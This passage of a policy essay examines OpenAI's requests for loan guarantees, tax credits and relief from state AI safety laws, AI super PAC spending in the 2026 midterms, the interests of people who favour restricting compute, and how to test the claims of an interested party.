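The project loses $10 million on average, but with the guarantee the owners expect to gain, so they build it. Without the guarantee, lenders would demand $130 million after a success to make up for their losses after a failure. The owners would then get back an average of $10 million on the $20 million they put in, so they would drop the project. A guarantee could still make sense if the data centre brought the public more than $10 million of other benefits, but the company should have to show what those benefits were. The government could also charge $25 million for the guarantee, its average cost to taxpayers.

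Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that administration officials said on 7 November that they had no plans for a backstop. DZRH News' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025) reports that Altman repeated his request for the tax credit the same day. In an earlier letter, available from the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" but said that taxpayers should not bear the risk while executives and investors took the profit.

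In his statement, Altman said he could imagine governments buying a lot of computing power and getting "to decide how to use it". Four months later he told a BlackRock audience that such decisions almost always go badly.

### Safety laws add little to the cost of compute

The objection is strongest against OpenAI's request for relief from state safety laws. Lehane complained in March that states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year and said the resulting patchwork could slow innovation, though most such bills never become law. In October he asked that companies working voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, be protected from state laws on the safety of the most advanced models. A company could therefore avoid binding state laws by joining a partnership that it could presumably leave.

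By a rough calculation, relaxing safety rules would add little compute. Suppose a state law that requires safety plans and incident reports costs OpenAI $20 million a year, mostly in salaries. If the company spent that money on GPU-hours at $3 each instead, it could run about 760 more GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, so its compute would grow by less than 0.05 per cent.

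Regulatory delays could cost developers more than paperwork would. If a law kept a new model off the market for three months, OpenAI would lose revenue it might have spent on data centres. Legal liability could cost even more, because investors may hesitate to lend to a company that could face billions of dollars in damages. But those damages would compensate people the company had harmed. Shielding the company from them would work like the free loan guarantee, except that accident victims would bear the risk instead of taxpayers.

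The case for a single national law is reasonable. A model is the same product in Ohio as in California, and 50 slightly different reporting forms would waste time. Lehane also accepted that states could try out policies on child safety and AI education. But the case for a single law is about how to write safety laws, and a shortage of chips doesn't strengthen it.

### Campaigns and lobbying in 2026

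Federal preemption of state AI laws has been hard to win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates still objected. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of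 state laws* (2026). Whether blocking state laws weakens regulation depends on what replaces them, and compulsory audits are much stricter than the voluntary partnership OpenAI had suggested.

By September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything on AI before the elections except a weak bill on electricity costs (News From The States, *'Dumbfounds us all'*, 2026). OpenAI was also working with the states. Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that while Lehane called this state-by-state route "reverse federalism", OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign group that wanted Congress to override the states.

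That group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not co-ordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman and some of OpenAI's investors provided much of its money. A rival network, Public First, favours tighter rules and has received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit group on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores.

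Bores had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. He lost his primary in June, but told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The networks then became more cautious, and Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

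The AI super PACs' spending achieved little in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although part of the AI industry funds Public First. Win rates can mislead in any case. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs raise theirs by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win.

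In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that the new Congress wants stricter rules, but they would have to survive a presidential veto. If Congress and the president block each other, state laws will stay in force, and companies that spent heavily to get rid of them will have to comply.

### What OpenAI's defenders can reply

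The abundance argument can be sound even if Altman stands to profit from it, because what he hopes to earn doesn't affect whether more data centres would lower the price of compute. The Foundation for Economic Education, which sells no AI models, makes much the same case for building as he does. The best evidence that AI has become cheaper comes from outside researchers.

Defenders can also cite Altman's view that the democratic process should set the rules for AI, with companies like his having "a real voice". His critics can point to Leading the Future, but campaign spending is a legal part of American democracy, and Congress is elected just as state legislatures are. Brockman's donations were his own, not OpenAI's. This defense would be more convincing if OpenAI said which rules it would accept after losing the argument. A company concedes little if it respects the voters' decision only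 when Congress makes it and opposes most of what Congress might decide.

Developers have supported some rules. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's law on the safety of advanced AI. Many people accused Altman of wanting licences to keep out smaller competitors. By 2025 OpenAI was asking for lighter rules, and critics again accused it of self-interest. Both accusations may be fair, since a company's interests change as its rivals catch up. But because critics can accuse a company of self-interest whether it asks for more regulation or less, the accusation doesn't help settle which is right.

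### Who gains from scarcity and control

Supporters of restriction have interests too. A pause on new data centres benefits the owners of existing ones. If it kept the hourly rent for a GPU $2 higher than it would otherwise be, a company with 100,000 GPUs, all rented out, would earn an extra $1.75 billion a year. Such a company could sincerely oppose new construction for environmental reasons, but its financial interest would still be relevant to judging its argument.

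Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Amodei has long given national security as the reason. The controls would also hold back the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude, and leave more chips for American customers, including Anthropic, one of the largest. Chips kept out of Asia contributed to the fall in American chip rents in November 2026. Nvidia, which would like to sell those chips, usually argues against controls.

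Licensing tends to suit companies that can already afford it. It also suits officials, since an agency that grants licences needs staff, and its former employees can find well-paid work advising applicants. Few officials would think of themselves as selling favours. But an official who approves a dangerous shipment will be blamed, while nobody hears about a hospital that waited a year for its chips, so caution is usually better for an official's career.

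Those who would receive reserved compute also have a stake. University researchers who recommend public computing programmes would use them, and a safety organisation that calls for more outside testing may hope to do some of it. Politicians gain votes by opposing unpopular data centres. On the other side, construction workers gain from building data centres, and OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions on the morning of Altman's speech, according to Rev.

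These interests differ in size and in how openly people state them. A professor who wants 1,000 GPU-hours has less at stake than a company that wants a $175 billion tax credit, and less money to spend on lobbying, but the professor's argument still needs evidence.

### What to ask of an interested party

A reader should first ask for evidence that others can check. Lehane's October letter cited an "OpenAI internal analysis" which found that the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to American economic growth over three years. Without seeing the method, readers can't tell how much of that growth would come from the construction itself. His claim about the slow power line is much easier to check, because the line and its permits are on the public record.

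Each request also needs its own justification. OpenAI asked for power lines, tax credits and protection from safety laws in the same documents, and a reader who likes the power lines may accept the rest without examining it. In a June policy paper, OpenAI (2025) cited Altman's view that with abundant energy and intelligence, and good governance, people "can theoretically have anything else". A claim that broad could support almost any request. Readers can test a request by imagining that it came from a company they distrust, or by asking whether it would still make sense if a competitor benefited.

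A good way to test an AI company's sincerity is to attach conditions to what it requests. If OpenAI wants subsidies because the public needs more compute, it should be willing to serve its rivals on equal terms, pay a fair price for any guarantee, and return the money if it doesn't build. Likewise, a company that asks for licensing should accept an exemption for small developers, and one that asks for export controls should support a date on which Congress reviews them. A refusal doesn't prove bad faith, because the condition may be badly designed, but the company should then have to explain the flaw and propose an alternative that would protect the public equally well.
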